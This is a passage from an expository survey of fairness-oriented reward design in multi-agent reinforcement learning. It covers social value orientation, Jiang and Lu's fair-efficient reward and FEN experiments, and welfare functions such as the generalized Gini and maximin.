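An agent with an envy term loses reward whenever someone already ahead of it gains more. But many people behave differently. About half of Charness and Rabin's subjects gave up 25 so that another player would receive 350 more. Social psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to measure how much weight a person gives to others' rewards relative to their own. McKee and colleagues brought SVO into multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020, partly to challenge the practice of giving every agent in a group the same preferences. They point out that human groups sustain cooperation among members who care about one another to very different degrees.

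### From a payoff matrix to an angle

The idea comes from interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978. In their terms, a player turns the "given matrix" of payoffs into an "effective matrix" by applying an "outcome transformation". An altruist might replace its own payoff with the other player's, while a competitor might subtract the other player's payoff from its own. The row player's payoffs in the example game change as follows.

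| Outcome for the row player | Given | Altruist | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cooperates alone | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Defects alone | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The altruist does better by cooperating whatever the other player does, and the competitor does better by defecting.

Psychologists draw the continuous range of preferences between and beyond these two types as a circle. The horizontal axis is a person's own reward, the vertical axis is the mean reward of everyone else, and the angle shows how the person weighs the two. At 0° only one's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the others' reward counts. Negative angles describe people who want others to earn less, and the competitor in the table is at −45°. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gives the usual bands for people: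 competitive below −12.04°, individualistic up to 22.45°, prosocial up to 57.15°, and altruistic above that.

### Two rewards under one name

Researchers use two different formulas for the shaped reward that trains an agent to have a given orientation, and they call both SVO.

In the angle form, which McKee and colleagues used in 2020, the agent has a target angle $\theta_i$. Its reward angle $\varphi_i$ describes how reward is actually divided between it and the others, and the agent pays a penalty for any gap between the two:

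$$\varphi_i = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}, \qquad u_i = r_i - w\,|\theta_i - \varphi_i|.$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the mean reward of the others, and $w$ sets the size of the penalty. If an agent gets 4 and the others average 2, its reward angle is arctan(2/4), or 26.6°. If its target is 45°, it is 18.4° short. As in inequity aversion, the comparison uses smoothed rewards.

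The linear form appeared two years later in an appendix to a study of people playing with artificial agents, by McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. It follows a model of human motives that Donald Griesinger and James Livingston published in 1973:

$$u_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i.$$

With rewards of 4 and 2, an agent at 45° receives (4 + 2) × 0.707 = 4.24. McKee, Bai and Fiske present this as a new implementation of the same concept, but it produces quite different preferences, as a comparison for two agents at 45° shows.

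| Own reward, other's reward | Linear form | Reward angle | Gap penalised by the angle form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | 4.24 | 0° | 45° |
| 4, 2 | 4.24 | 26.6° | 18.4° |
| 3, 3 | 4.24 | 45° | 0° |
| 0, 6 | 4.24 | 90° | 45° |
| 1, 1 | 1.41 | 45° | 0° |

The linear form ranks the outcomes by their total, so it gives the same value to all four ways of dividing 6 and a lower value to the equal division of 2. The penalty in the angle form depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so it is the same for 3 each and 1 each. The angle form also includes the agent's own reward as a separate term, which gives the agent some reason to prefer 3 each to 1 each, but the other agent's reward matters only through the ratio.

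The angle form behaves oddly at the ends of the scale. An agent with a target of 0° is simply selfish in the linear form, but in the angle form it is penalized whenever the others earn anything, which makes it slightly competitive. An agent with a target of 90° avoids the penalty in the angle form by earning nothing while the others earn something, whether that is 1 or 100. If nobody has earned anything, the reward angle is undefined because the ratio is zero divided by zero.

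The linear form has its own problem in larger groups because it uses the mean of the others' rewards instead of their sum. In a group of five, an agent at 45° values one unit for itself the same as one unit for each of the other four, so it prefers 1 unit for itself to 3 units shared among the others. For the agent to rank outcomes by the group's total reward, $\tan\theta$ must equal $N-1$, which for five agents means an angle of about 76°.

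Both versions remain in use. Guo and colleagues implemented the angle form in their 2025 test suite, three years after the linear form appeared. Results for "SVO agents" are therefore comparable only if the formulas match. Both versions also require each agent to know the others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) instead seeks cooperation among agents that cannot observe one another's rewards.

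### Cooperation and inequality under the two forms

Suppose that a player in the example game has the linear form and a partner who cooperates. Cooperating is worth $4\cos\theta + 4\sin\theta$ and defecting is worth $5\cos\theta + \sin\theta$. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$3\sin\theta \geq \cos\theta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \tan\theta \geq \tfrac{1}{3}, \quad \theta \geq 18.4^\circ.$$

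(The match with the 18.4° gap above is a coincidence.) If the partner defects, cooperating is worth $\cos\theta + 5\sin\theta$ and defecting $2\cos\theta + 2\sin\theta$, which gives the same condition. So above 18.4° the player cooperates with anyone, including a partner who always defects, an effect inequity aversion never had.

With two players, the Fehr–Schmidt formula has the same form as linear SVO, apart from a scaling factor, but its angle depends on whether the player is ahead or behind, while linear SVO's angle is fixed. For a player who is ahead, the formula gives $(1-\beta)$ times its own payoff plus β times the other's, so $\tan\theta = \beta/(1-\beta)$, and the guilt threshold of 0.25 found earlier corresponds to 18.4°. For a player who is behind, it gives $(1+\alpha)$ times its own payoff minus α times the other's. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the same agent therefore has an orientation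 of 45° when it is ahead and −26.6° when it is behind, which is well inside the competitive band.

The angle form behaves more like inequity aversion. A player with a target of 45° receives no penalty when both cooperate or both defect, but a lone defector and a lone cooperator are each 33.7° away from the target. Once $w$ is at least about 0.03 per degree, defecting against a cooperator is no better than cooperating. The penalty also makes cooperating with a defector worse, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt again.

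*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* provides evidence that the linear form's indifference to inequality matters in practice. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts fail. In one group of pairs, each agent received the average of both agents' rewards, which is the linear form at 45° up to scale. In all ten training runs, one agent did the cleaning and the other ate. These pairs had an equality score of 0.06, on a scale where 0 means that one agent takes everything.

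Wei and colleagues therefore added a second parameter to the linear form. Write κ for the altruism weight, the share of an agent's concern that goes to the other agent, so that $\tan\theta = \kappa/(1-\kappa)$. Their utility is

$$u_i = \left((1-\kappa)\,R_i^{\,q} + \kappa\,R_j^{\,q}\right)^{1/q},$$

computed on discounted future returns instead of past rewards. At $q = 1$ it is the plain weighted sum, and lower values of $q$ make unequal returns less valuable. With κ = 0.5 and $q = 0.2$, returns of 3 and 3 are worth 3, returns of 4 and 2 are worth 2.86, and returns of 6 and 0 are worth only 0.19. Agents trained with κ = 0.7 and $q = 0.2$ both cleaned in nine of ten runs, with an equality score of 0.77. They also collected about 70 per cent more than the pairs trained on the average reward, even though those pairs had the total as their objective. Presumably one cleaner could not keep the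 river clean when half its attempts failed, and the pairs had settled into a division of labour that neither agent had learned to leave. Wei and colleagues also found that altruism can go too far: equality and shared cleaning both collapsed when agents gave almost no weight to their own returns.

### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

If a game already has a good equilibrium, an agent that cares about its partner can help a pair reach it. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied this case with the weighted sum $(1-\kappa)R_i + \kappa R_j$. Two players each decide whether to hunt a stag or forage. Hunting together pays $h$ each and hunting alone pays $g$, while foraging pays $c$ if the other player hunts and $m$ if both forage, with $h > c \geq m > g$. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria. A selfish player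 should hunt only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability above

$$p^* = \frac{m-g}{(h-c)+(m-g)}.$$

Their experiments set $h = 2$ and $c = m = 1$ and varied $g$. If $g$ is −2, a selfish player needs to be 75 per cent sure that its partner will hunt before hunting itself. A player with κ = 0.5 also counts the loss its partner would suffer by hunting alone, which lowers the threshold to 37.5 per cent. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the range of starting beliefs from which a pair ends up hunting grows with either player's κ, and that a high enough κ in just one player makes hunting the only stable result. With the payoffs they used, κ must reach 1, complete selflessness, because a lone hunter does nothing for a partner who forages. At κ = 0.5, the value they tested, the theorem implies that hunting is more likely but not certain.

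The experiments support this. In pairs of simple learning agents, making one agent prosocial improved the chance of hunting almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither arrangement always succeeded. This is useful to a designer who controls only one agent, since the pair's success also raises that agent's own return.

Larger groups were less cooperative. When five agents played on a star network, where the other four played only with the middle agent, making the middle agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all would hunt. When everyone played with everyone else, making one agent prosocial had little effect. In a "weak-link" game, five agents each chose an effort from 0 to 5, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group. Even five prosocial agents coordinated badly, probably because an agent that raises its effort alone helps no one.

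Peysakhovich and Lerer then tested games on a 5-by-5 grid. In one, plants were worth 1 point to whoever picked them young, or 2 points to both players once mature. Making just one agent prosocial helped, since its partner soon learned that waiting earned more points. In another, the agents gained 5 points each if they stepped on a moving stag together, but an agent that did so alone lost points. One prosocial agent made little difference in this game. The stag chased the nearest agent, which was moving at random early in training and mostly learned to run away. A prosocial reward changes what an agent gains from a joint success, but the agents still have to reach one by chance.

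These results are from 2017 and concern games in which nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma, other agents may exploit a prosocial agent. They add that rewards that depend on other agents' luck are noisier and slow down learning.

### Do different angles produce different behaviour?

In 2020, McKee and colleagues studied one mixed population in each of their two games, with agents' target angles spread around 75°. Over 100 episodes, agents with higher angles in one game more often left the last apple in a patch and kept farther from other agents. In the other game, Cleanup, they removed more waste and tended to leave for the river while apples remained. On average, though, the agents acted more selfishly than their targets implied.

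Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, using the linear form without smoothing. In their two-player games, agents walk around a map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" resources. When two agents meet, the mixes they carry determine their payoffs, which follow Stag Hunt, Chicken or Prisoner's Dilemma. For each game, they trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° and compared them with four selfish agents, using three random seeds.

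The selfish agents ended up carrying similar mixes of resources, while the SVO agents' mixes differed clearly, and those with higher SVO angles carried more cooperative resources. The paper describes this ratio backwards. The pattern also held in a five-player game in which agents eat mushrooms, where some kinds reward the eater and others reward the rest of the group.

Madhushani and colleagues wanted this variety because an agent trained with many kinds of partner should cope better with unfamiliar ones. They froze the SVO agents, trained a new selfish learner against them, and tested it with partners it had not trained with. A second version also included copies of these SVO agents from earlier in their training. The scores below run from 0 for the worst agent in a test to 1 for the best.

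| Game | Mixed SVO partners | Selfish partners | Mixed SVO, with earlier copies | Selfish, with earlier copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 |

The paper claims better performance with strangers "in some situations", and its results support little more than that. Training with mixed partners performed better in two of the eight comparisons, by 0.020 and 0.007, and the table does not report the spread across the three seeds. The evidence is stronger that the learners acquired a different skill. In the Stag Hunt, learners trained with selfish partners always defected, whereas those trained with mixed partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

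No such skill emerged in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Madhushani and colleagues explain that their SVO agents either always cooperated or always defected, and defecting is the best response to both. This follows from the linear form. With the payoffs they used, an agent above 33.7° gains by cooperating whatever its partner does, and an agent below 14.0° gains by defecting. All four training angles lie outside the range between these values. An agent inside that range would not reciprocate either, because its best move in a single encounter is the opposite of its partner's. Varying the angle therefore does not produce partners that reciprocate cooperation.

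### How people judge SVO agents

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained agents in Coins with the linear form at 0° and at 45°. Only the agents at 45° learned to leave their partner's coins alone, as with Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfish and summed rewards. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its actions with random ones. In three experiments, 501 people then played with the agents.

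In the first experiment, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds for ten cents a point, rated each agent's warmth and competence, and said which agents they preferred. They rated the 45° agents much warmer than the selfish ones and preferred them. Each additional unit of warmth relative to the other agent multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23. Each additional unit of competence multiplied the odds by 0.78, so people liked the more competent agents slightly less. The second experiment, with 99 people and no negative payoffs, gave similar multipliers of 2.63 for warmth and 0.81 for competence.

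People's stated preferences may differ from their choices, so in the third experiment, 301 people each played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Perceived warmth again predicted the choice (odds ratio 2.10), while perceived competence had no significant effect. The ratings explained 24 per cent of the variation in choices, and the player's score explained 10 per cent.

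The comparison with score somewhat overstates how well the ratings predict people's choices. People rated the agents just before choosing, so "warm" may partly have meant "I would play with this one again". A partner that leaves your coins alone also helps your score, particularly if you take some of its coins, and one player described a 45° agent as "easy to pick on". But many players who took their partner's coins reported feeling guilty, and warmth still predicted preferences after the researchers controlled for score. The study shows that people can notice the effects of a change in the training reward within a minute of play, and that the change affects which agent they choose.

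### Orientation given in a prompt

Much of the work on SVO in 2025 and 2026 uses large language models, which receive their orientation as an instruction instead of a reward. The 2025 study that lists the human bands assigned SVO angles to language-model players in Port of Mars, a resource-management game. Players with selfish angles far more often proposed trades that asked for more than they offered. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) similarly assigns orientations to the leaders of simulated groups. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) instead calculates an SVO angle during play from two players' positions and speeds.

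The most detailed test against human behaviour is in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, October 2026). It used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns to either stop and keep 75 per cent of a growing sum or pass the decision to the other. If nobody stops, the players get nothing in one version and split the sum equally in the other. The human data came from 326 people and included each person's measured SVO.

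Eight language models played first without an SVO profile and then with the profiles of the human players. Higher SVO angles made the models less likely to stop, as in people. The profiles reduced the average distance from human behaviour by 25 per cent in the version where the sum vanishes and by 36 per cent in the version with an equal split. Most models still imitated people poorly. In the vanishing-sum version, a player that stopped with a probability of one half at every turn was closer to the human data than six of the eight models.

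Saponara and colleagues also measured the models' own SVO with the questionnaire psychologists use for people. The answers changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, so the models had no stable angle of their own, though they could apply one given to them. An agent trained on either SVO reward, by contrast, has its orientation built into its policy.

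## Rewarding agents for staying close to the average (the fair-efficient reward)

Researchers brought inequity aversion and social value orientation into multi-agent learning mainly to make agents cooperate. Jiang and Lu argue in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* that cooperation can raise a group's total reward without making the shares fair. This happened in Wei and colleagues' pairs, where one agent cleaned and the other ate. Jiang and Lu therefore designed a reward that combines efficiency and fairness and that each agent can pursue separately.

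### From a group measure to an individual reward

In Jiang and Lu's setting, $n$ agents compete for a limited resource, such as processor time or network bandwidth. An agent's reward at each step depends only on what it holds at that step. Agent $i$'s utility $u_i$ is its average reward per step so far, and $\bar u$ is the mean utility of the group. They measure fairness by the coefficient of variation (CV), whose square is the sum of $(u_i/\bar u - 1)^2$ over all agents, divided by $n-1$.

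No single agent controls this number, since it depends on what everyone does. But if one agent's behaviour hardly changes $\bar u$, the only part of the sum it can affect is its own term, the square of its relative distance from the average. Jiang and Lu assume that this is the case because selfish agents easily use up a limited resource, which keeps $\bar u$ near its maximum. Each agent can then make the group more equal by reducing its own distance. The fair-efficient reward puts that distance in the denominator:

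$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\varepsilon + \left|u_i/\bar u - 1\right|}.$$

The constant $c$ is the largest reward an agent can get in one step, so the numerator, which is the same for every agent, measures how well the group uses the resource. The denominator grows as the agent moves away from the average in either direction. The small constant ε prevents division by zero and sets how sharply the reward falls with that distance. At ε = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, an agent 10 per cent above or below the average gets half of what it would get at the average.

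With $c = 1$ and ε = 0.1, the formula gives these rewards:

| Agent's position | Average utility | Own utility | Fair-efficient reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Earning double the average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Earning nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| In an equal group with half the output | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The agent that earns double the average would get a higher reward in the equal group, although its own utility would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Equality would raise its reward as long as the group kept more than about 9 per cent of its original output, so the formula can favour levelling down. The formula also gives the same reward to an agent that earns double the average and one that earns nothing. The Fehr–Schmidt formula includes an agent's own payoff as a separate term, but here the payoff affects the reward only through the agent's distance from the average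 and its small contribution to that average.

### Two propositions and their assumptions

Jiang and Lu's first proposition is that if all agents follow optimal policies over an infinite horizon, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no agent could get more without another getting less. Suppose part of the resource is idle. The agents could divide the idle part in proportion to what each already has. Every ratio $u_i/\bar u$ would stay the same and $\bar u$ would rise, so every agent's reward would rise. An outcome with idle resources is therefore not optimal.

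The second proposition is that the agents divide a fully used resource equally. If some had more than the average, they could give up the excess for the poorer agents to take, which would raise the rewards.

A shorter argument gives the same result. Because the resource is limited, $\bar u$ has a maximum, and no agent's reward can exceed that maximum divided by $c\varepsilon$. All agents reach this bound only if they use the whole resource and split it equally. The argument works for any reward that rises with the average and falls with distance from it, so it supports the view of a NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* who called the choice of formula "fairly arbitrary". Another reviewer found the propositions "uninformative" and wanted a formal proof that the reward minimises the CV.

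A bigger limitation is that both proofs allow all agents to change their behaviour together, whereas an independent learner has to find improvements by changing only its own. Suppose four agents each hold a resource 10 per cent of the time and leave it idle for the remaining 60 per cent. Each has a fair-efficient reward of 1. If they split the idle time equally, each would get 2.5. But if one agent takes all of it, its utility rises to 0.7, the average rises to 0.25, and its reward falls to 0.13. Taking only a little of the idle time would also lower its reward, so this equal but wasteful arrangement is a Nash equilibrium.

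*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar decline in a traffic-light simulation. This probably happened because several agents behaved badly at once, the average fell, and the others lowered their own performance to match. The paper's own method did better than Jiang and Lu's in later comparisons.

The proofs also assume that agents can pass the resource around over time, that the horizon is infinite, and that one agent's utility has little effect on the average. These are reasonable approximations for a shared processor. A thousand steps are enough for four agents to take nearly equal turns, but each agent's utility makes up a quarter of the average.

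In Cleanup, agents must do unrewarded work to produce the resource, and selfish agents do not come near the maximum average. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) found the same in a four-agent version, where methods that rely heavily on individual rewards failed to learn. One agent that starts cleaning can raise the average from zero, so the third assumption fails badly. The formula is also undefined until an agent eats the first apple, because $u_i/\bar u$ is zero divided by zero.

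In Harvest, unpicked apples make new apples grow. If agents divided up all the remaining apples, as the first proof requires, they would lower the average for the rest of the episode. One agent can do much of this damage alone by eating the last apple in a patch. The finite horizon also matters in Harvest, because agents cannot use a patch that never regrows to equalize their shares later. The horizon matters less in Cleanup, because agents could take turns cleaning within an episode.

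The reward might help in these games even without the proofs. Suppose one of five agents cleans and earns nothing while the others earn 0.25 each. The average is 0.2, so the cleaner gets a fair-efficient reward of 0.18 and the others get 0.57 each. If they took turns cleaning and split the same total equally, each would get 2. So agents would have a reason both to clean and to rotate the work. But Jiang and Lu tested the reward only in games about sharing or collecting resources, where no agent has to do unrewarded work to make the resources available.

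### A controller with one selfish option

An agent next to a free resource should take it if it is behind the average and leave it if it is ahead. Jiang and Lu argue that a single policy has trouble learning to do both. Their Fair-Efficient Network, or FEN (also a Chinese word for "share", as Jiang and Lu note on their code page), therefore gives each agent a controller and four sub-policies. Training proceeds as follows:

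1. The controller receives the agent's local observation and selects a sub-policy.
2. That sub-policy chooses the agent's actions for a fixed number of steps, 25 or 50 depending on the experiment, and then learns from them.
3. The agent updates its estimate of the group average and calculates its fair-efficient reward. The controller selects again.
4. At the end of the episode, the controller learns from the fair-efficient rewards that followed its choices.

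Only the controller trains on the fair-efficient reward. One sub-policy trains on the extrinsic reward, so it is selfish. Each of the other three receives $\log p(z \mid o)$, where $p(z \mid o)$ is the probability that the controller would select sub-policy $z$ given observation $o$. A sub-policy gets a higher reward for moving the agent to places where the controller would select it again, so the three learn to behave differently. An added entropy term encourages exploration by rewarding randomness in the choice of actions.

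This training does not use any measure of fairness. In one experiment, the three sub-policies learned to stay away from the resources, each mostly in a different part of the map. The controller tended to select the selfish sub-policy when the agent was below the average and one of the others when it was above. Much of FEN's fairness therefore seems to come from agents leaving resources to others once they are above the average.

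To calculate the reward, an agent needs to know $\bar u$. In large groups it can estimate the average with a gossip algorithm, in which agents exchange numbers only with neighbours they can see. Each agent starts with its own utility as its estimate and repeatedly applies

$$\bar u_i \leftarrow \bar u_i + \sum_{j \in \mathcal N_i} \frac{\bar u_j - \bar u_i}{\max(d_i, d_j) + 1},$$

where $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours and $d_i$ is their number. Take three agents in a row with utilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, where only adjacent agents see each other. After one round their estimates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and after two they are about 0.43, 0.3 and 0.17. They approach the true average of 0.3 because whatever one neighbour adds to its estimate, the other subtracts. Jiang and Lu call the resulting training fully decentralised. A reviewer of *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*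 objected that the agents still need one another's utilities, which are generally private.

### Job scheduling

Jiang and Lu compared FEN with agents trained on five other objectives: each agent's own reward, inequity aversion, the group's average return, the minimum return, and the minimum plus 0.01 times the average. They ran each method five times in each experiment.

In job scheduling, four agents move on a 5-by-5 grid with one resource. An agent earns 1 for each step it spends on the resource, and only one agent can occupy it at a time. In the table, "use" is the share of steps on which an agent occupied the resource.

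| Training | Use | CV | Lowest utility | Highest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Average | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Minimum plus average | 63% | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| FEN without hierarchy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Average, with hierarchy | 84% | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
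| Minimum, with hierarchy | 62% | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Minimum plus average, with hierarchy | 71% | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

With FEN, the resource was in use 6 percentage points less of the time than with selfish agents, but the worst-off agent held it 18 per cent of the time instead of never. The ablations, which remove or swap parts of the method, suggest that the reward and the hierarchy serve different purposes. With the fair-efficient reward alone, agents shared the resource almost as equally as with full FEN but left it idle 43 per cent of the time. Adding the hierarchy to the other objectives mostly helped, but none of them matched FEN. Jiang and Lu also tried a single central policy that controlled all four agents, but it used the resource only 12 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the objective.

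The comparison with inequity aversion is less convincing. Jiang and Lu used α = 5 and β = 0.05, the weights that had worked best in Cleanup and Harvest, and they acknowledge that other weights might give very different results. Their formula for this baseline also compares rewards without smoothing. If they trained the agents that way, the penalty could not distinguish taking turns from a monopoly, a problem that smoothing solves.

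A hierarchy may also be unnecessary in other tasks. Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated vehicles without one. They added a fairness reward based on the inverse of the CV of distances travelled, and assigned goals during training to limit the longest journey. Fairness improved by about 21 per cent and total distance rose by 7 per cent compared with vehicles trained to minimise total distance. The goal assignments account for part of the fairness gain, so this is only indirect evidence about the fair-efficient reward.

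### The Matthew effect

The second experiment models the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer. Ten agents of different sizes and speeds chase three "ghosts". An agent that eats a ghost receives a reward of 1 and becomes larger and faster, up to a limit. A new ghost then appears elsewhere.

| Training | Total eaten | CV | Fewest | Most | Episodes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
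| Own reward | 791 | 0.86 | 1 | 202 | 100 |
| Inequity aversion | 702 | 0.80 | 2 | 152 | 1,000 |
| Average | 527 | 0.86 | 2 | 126 | 1,000 |
| Minimum | 18 | 2.04 | 0 | 7 | 6,000 |
| Minimum plus average | 441 | 0.85 | 1 | 103 | 2,000 |
| FEN | 830 | 0.06 | 79 | 94 | 300 |
| FEN with gossip | 841 | 0.07 | 76 | 95 | 300 |
| FEN without hierarchy | 251 | 0.06 | 23 | 26 | 6,000 |

FEN had the highest total and the greatest equality, although its 5 per cent lead in total over selfish agents is within the variation between runs. The rules help to explain why equality did not noticeably reduce the total here. An agent reaches maximum size and speed after eating 22 to 28 ghosts, depending on where it starts. All ten FEN agents passed that point, while some selfish agents hardly grew.

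Jiang and Lu also replaced the three non-selfish sub-policies with random movement after training. The group still ate 834 ghosts, with a CV of 0.08, though the worst-off agent's count fell from 79 to 66. This suggests that in this game, the sub-policies helped mainly by giving the controller an alternative to selfishness, and their special training added little.

Gossip made almost no difference in this experiment, but it may matter elsewhere. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* re-ran job scheduling and found that FEN had a CV of 0.37 and resource use of 93 per cent with the exact average, compared with 0.84 and 72 per cent with gossip, though results varied widely between runs.

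### The manufacturing plant

In the third experiment, five agents collect gems of three types on an 8-by-8 grid. Each agent makes its own part from a different combination of gems. It receives a reward of 0.01 for each gem it collects and 1 for each part it makes. A finished product needs one part from each agent, so the agent that makes the fewest parts determines how many products can be finished.

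| Training | Gems used in products | CV | Products | Most parts by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 28% | 0.38 | 19 | 58 |
| Inequity aversion | 27% | 0.27 | 19 | 42 |
| Average | 13% | 0.63 | 9 | 71 |
| Minimum | 29% | 0.26 | 20 | 41 |
| Minimum plus average | 34% | 0.28 | 23 | 45 |
| FEN | 82% | 0.10 | 48 | 63 |
| FEN without hierarchy | 22% | 0.18 | 15 | 24 |

FEN made more than twice as many products as any baseline, but the reported percentages of gems used are inconsistent. Jiang and Lu give a total of 700 gems, and each product takes 12. FEN's 48 products therefore account for 82 per cent, as reported, but 19 products should account for 33 per cent, not 27 or 28. The other rows fit a total of 800, which *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used after finding that Jiang and Lu's paper and code had different settings.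 If the baselines did have 800 gems, FEN's lead in products is more impressive. Jiang and Lu also told the later team that the selfish sub-policy had to be trained separately beforehand in this experiment.

In *DECAF*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) adapted all three games so that a central allocator decides which agent gets which resource. FEN did badly in these versions. In job scheduling, its total was 95 but its worst-off agent got nothing, while one of Kumar and Yeoh's methods reached a total of 88 with a minimum of 17. In the plant, FEN's total was 13, compared with about 100 for their methods. FEN did much better in a new game where five agents compete for one resource at each step, and its agents shared the resource almost equally. Jiang and Lu designed FEN for agents that act on their own, so the central allocator put it at a disadvantage.

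## Maximising a welfare function of all agents' returns

Inequity aversion, social value orientation and the fair-efficient reward all make each agent's reward depend on its position relative to others. The designer then has to guess which individual rewards will produce a fair group. The alternative is to score each distribution of returns with a welfare function and train every agent to reach the best distribution available. This puts fairness in the group's objective, so the agents' rewards don't need envy or guilt terms.

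*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies this approach to systems such as traffic lights, where one designer controls all the agents and the people affected are road users. It therefore applies the welfare function to users' returns. For example, an agent controlling a junction may serve two roads, each with its own return. If each agent's only user is itself, the setting is the same as in Cleanup or Harvest.

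### Three axioms

The paper calls a welfare function $\phi$ fair if it has three properties:

- Efficiency: if a change makes someone better off and nobody worse off, welfare rises.
- Impartiality: if two agents swap returns, welfare stays the same.
- Equity: if a richer agent gives some of its return to a poorer one, welfare rises, provided that the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

The equity axiom is also called the Pigou–Dalton principle, after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. If agent $j$'s return exceeds agent $i$'s by more than ε, moving ε from $j$ to $i$ must increase $\phi$.

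Several measures from earlier sections fail one of these tests. The sum of returns fails the equity test because a transfer leaves it unchanged. The equality score fails the efficiency test because it is the same whether five agents get 1 each or 10 each. The Fehr–Schmidt formula also failed the efficiency test when it ranked payoffs of 10, 8 and 1 above payoffs of 16, 8 and 5, even though the second set gives two agents more and none less.

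The axioms do not determine how much total return a group should give up for equality. Suppose two agents can have returns of (9, 1) or (4, 4). Neither option is better for both agents, and no transfer turns one into the other because the totals differ. The three axioms therefore do not rank the two options, and the designer has to choose a particular function.

### Four welfare functions

The generalized Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives lower returns more weight:

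$$G_w(R) = w_1 R_{(1)} + w_2 R_{(2)} + \dots + w_N R_{(N)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_N > 0.$$

Here $R_{(1)}$ is the lowest return and $R_{(N)}$ the highest. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, returns of (9, 1) give 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 9, or about 3.67, and returns of (4, 4) give 4.

Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which is the same as maximising the product of the returns. Maximin maximises only the lowest return.

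| Returns | Sum | Product | Gini function (2/3, 1/3) | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 10 | 9 | 3.67 | 1 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The Gini function favours (4, 4) over (9, 1) only if the poorer agent's weight is above 5/8. Of the other functions, only the sum favours (9, 1). For five agents, the Gini function with weights of 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25 equals the mean return times the equality score. The group with returns of 40, 5, 5, 0 and 0 then scores 10 × 0.32 = 3.2, compared with 10 for the group where everyone has 10 and 1 for the group where everyone has 1.

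Maximin satisfies the axioms only in a weak form. If returns of 1, 5 and 9 become 1, 7 and 7, the poorest agent still has 1, so maximin welfare does not improve. The same happens if the richest agent's return rises from 9 to 20. A stricter version, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on.

A family of functions from research on computer networks covers the range from the plain sum to maximin. It adds up $U_\rho(R_i)$ over all agents, where

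$$U_\rho(x) = \frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho} \quad (\rho \neq 1), \qquad U_1(x) = \log x.$$

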